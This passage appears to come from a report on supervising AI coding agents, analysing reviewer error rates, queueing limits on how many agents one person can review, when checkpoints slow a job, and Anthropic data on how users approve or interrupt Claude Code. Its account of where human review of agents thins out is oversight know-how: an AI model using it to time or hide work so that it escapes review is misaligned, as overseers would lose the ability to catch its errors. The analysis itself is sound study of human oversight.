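Rejecting two good blocks in ten adds about five hours, which cancels the benefit of the merge check. If the reviewer also misses some errors, false alarms make the accepted job slightly less likely to be right, because each extra attempt is another chance for a faulty block to get through.

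As agents improve, a larger share of rejections will be false alarms. Take a reviewer who misses one faulty subtask in ten and rejects one good subtask in ten. If the agent gets 90% of subtasks right, half of the rejections are correct. If it gets 99% right, only about one rejection in 12 is correct. At the Hewlett-Packard plant, a false alarm cost as much as a real defect, because staff had to rule out every possible cause before they could conclude nothing was wrong. A reviewer who sends an agent to look for a nonexistent bug wastes effort in the same way, and the agent may break something that worked.

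Reviewers may also get worse when errors become rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial plants, which argued that automation takes away the routine practice people need when something unusual happens. It notes that nobody has measured this effect in people who supervise software agents.

A company can measure how often its reviewers miss errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors in the work sent to them for approval and counting how many they catch under a normal workload. The estimate is rough unless many errors are planted. If reviewers miss five of 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. By the calculation above, the job could then be anywhere from very dependable to wrong about a quarter of the time.

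### How many agents can one person review?

Review is a subtask like any other, and it can have a queue. Research on robots offers a simple starting point. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that name for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula,

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1,$$

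where $NT$ is how long a robot can work without attention and $IT$ is how long the person needs to attend to it. If an agent works for two hours and then needs 15 minutes of review, one person can serve at most $120/15 + 1 = 9$ agents. If the agent becomes ten times as fast and the review takes as long as before, the limit falls to 1.8, so one person can't even keep two agents fully occupied.

The reviewer can keep up with nine agents without making any wait only if each agent finishes just as the reviewer becomes free. If working times and review times follow exponential distributions with the same averages, agents have to wait for review.

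| Agents per reviewer | Reviewer busy | Average wait before review starts | Completed reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 9 min | 2.1 |
| 7 | 69% | 17 min | 2.8 |
| 9 | 83% | 28 min | 3.3 |
| 12 | 95% | 55 min | 3.8 |

Increasing the number of agents by a third, from nine to 12, adds only about 15% more reviewed work. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which people's performance dropped markedly when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit here would be seven agents.

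In a simulation of one person supervising four military drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can manage, by up to 67%. A cut that large would reduce nine agents to three. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. Having agents pause for review avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't help when an agent fails to detect its own error. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer model predicts capacity more accurately than formulas based on how long a robot can work alone.

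### Why busy reviewers become slow and selective

Waits are longer if work keeps arriving however long the queue gets, as it does when a whole company sends work to one expert. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for this case. If the reviewer is busy a share $\rho$ of the time, and review times have mean $m$ and coefficient of variation $c$, the average wait before a review starts is

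$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot m.$$

In the simplest queue, review times are exponentially distributed, so $c=1$. The average wait is four review times at 80% load and nine at 90%. If reviews average 15 minutes, the wait at 90% load is two and a quarter hours. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, it would be half as long.

Sharing a queue between reviewers also shortens the wait. An approximation in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) gives an average wait of about 4.3 review times when two people share a queue and are both busy 90% of the time. Sharing works only if either person can review any piece of work.

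Rework makes task times more variable. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a person takes an hour to do a task without AI. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft but misses some errors, which later need long repairs. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but waits get longer when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. With one task every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42.

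When the queue is long, careful review of one task delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer should do to keep the combined cost of errors and delay as low as possible. The answer is to skip any draft whose chance of being wrong is below

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work, $\kappa$ measures how quickly review finds errors, and $K$ is the cost of an error that escapes. In their example, a shift towards riskier drafts makes the queue longer and raises the threshold from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of being wrong would get a review in the first case and none in the second.

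So a planned checkpoint doesn't guarantee a proper check when reviewers are busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. The shop would do better to drop the merge check openly than to have an overloaded reviewer approve the modules unread.

### When do checks delay the job more than they help?

If the agent stops and waits for each review, the wait and the review are both on the critical path. A check then makes the job finish sooner only if the rework it prevents takes longer than the delay it causes. The table shows the longest delay per review at which an extra check still shortens the shop's job. It assumes that the final check causes the same delay and that all reviews are perfect.

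| Chance that each subtask is right | Check after the opening sequence | Additional check at the merge point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 hours | 4 h 6 min |
| 0.95 | 4 h 33 min | 1 h 12 min |
| 0.99 | 33 min | 11 min |

When reviewers are busy 90% of the time, a 15-minute review takes an average of two and a half hours, including the wait. Even with that delay, both checks make the job faster if the agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each subtask. At 0.95, the merge check slows the job down, and at 0.99, both do. As agents become more reliable, checks that were once worthwhile can therefore delay the work for little benefit. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable, though checks that prevent irreversible harm may be worth keeping even if they slow the job.

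The shop can avoid some of the delay by reviewing each module as soon as the agent finishes it. If each review takes 15 minutes, leaving all six until the merge point delays the joint test by an hour and a half. The modules finish at different times, so if the reviewer starts on each one as it arrives, usually only the last review or two will delay the test. Similarly, reviewing a branch with plenty of slack doesn't delay the project, but reviewing a subtask with a high criticality index usually does.

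An agent can also keep working while a person reviews its work. If the review finds nothing wrong, the job loses no time. If it finds a mistake, the agent has to throw away what it built in the meantime, but as long as that work is easy to undo, the job finishes no later than if the agent had waited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a rejection may arrive after the agent has done things that depend on the rejected step. The shop's agent could start on the modules while someone reviews the database design, but it should wait for approval before switching the live shop to the new system.

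### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's Claude Code, where users have to approve each action by default. Anthropic found in February 2026 that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts.) Experienced users seem to stop approving every action and intervene occasionally instead.

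People were less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions by customers' agents had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent makes up for part of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, but they don't help with silent errors.

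We can learn little from these findings about supervising an agent on a job that lasts days, because the median turn took about 45 seconds and even the longest one in a thousand took only about 45 minutes.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per prompt. People therefore mostly control the opening subtasks, where the studies of failed runs suggest that many fatal errors begin. This may prevent some of those errors, but most of the agent's later choices go unreviewed unless someone checks the result.

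### Does human involvement make long jobs more reliable?

Gorman argues for human checks because people can notice kinds of errors that automatic checks weren't designed to catch. For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, the earlier limit of five steps becomes the interval between human checks, which Gorman treats as perfect. If the reviewer instead misses one in ten faulty stretches, a 100-step job with 20 checks comes out right about 90% of the time, compared with 37% without any checks.

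Gorman supports this by citing *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) as showing that reliability stabilises when people are in the loop but not when agents work alone. The paper did not measure that. In the study, people watched an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 work through 18 AI research tasks, some for more than 30 hours, and gave advice when it drifted off course. The researchers removed the bad steps from the records of this work and used the rest, including the human guidance, to train a different model, GLM-4.5. The trained model then worked on 20 test tasks without human guidance.

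| Version of GLM-4.5 | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Without the extra training | 11.9 |
| Trained on runs without human guidance | 12.7 |
| Trained on guided runs, bad steps included | 18.5 |
| Trained on guided runs, bad steps removed | 21.9 |

The original model stopped improving its results after about four hours on a task, while the version trained on guided runs with the bad steps removed kept improving for up to 16 hours. If anything, this counts against Gorman's conclusion, because a model that had learned from human advice worked productively for longer on its own. But there were only 20 test tasks and scores were low throughout, so we can infer little about how reliable such agents can become.

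Anthropic's data come closer to testing whether people help during a run. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% ended in verified success when the user appeared to be an expert in the task, compared with 4% for novices. The comparison adjusts for the type of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation. Experts may still choose tasks that are easier to rescue, and a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models could explain both changes, so the figures don't show whether more human checks would have helped or hurt those sessions.
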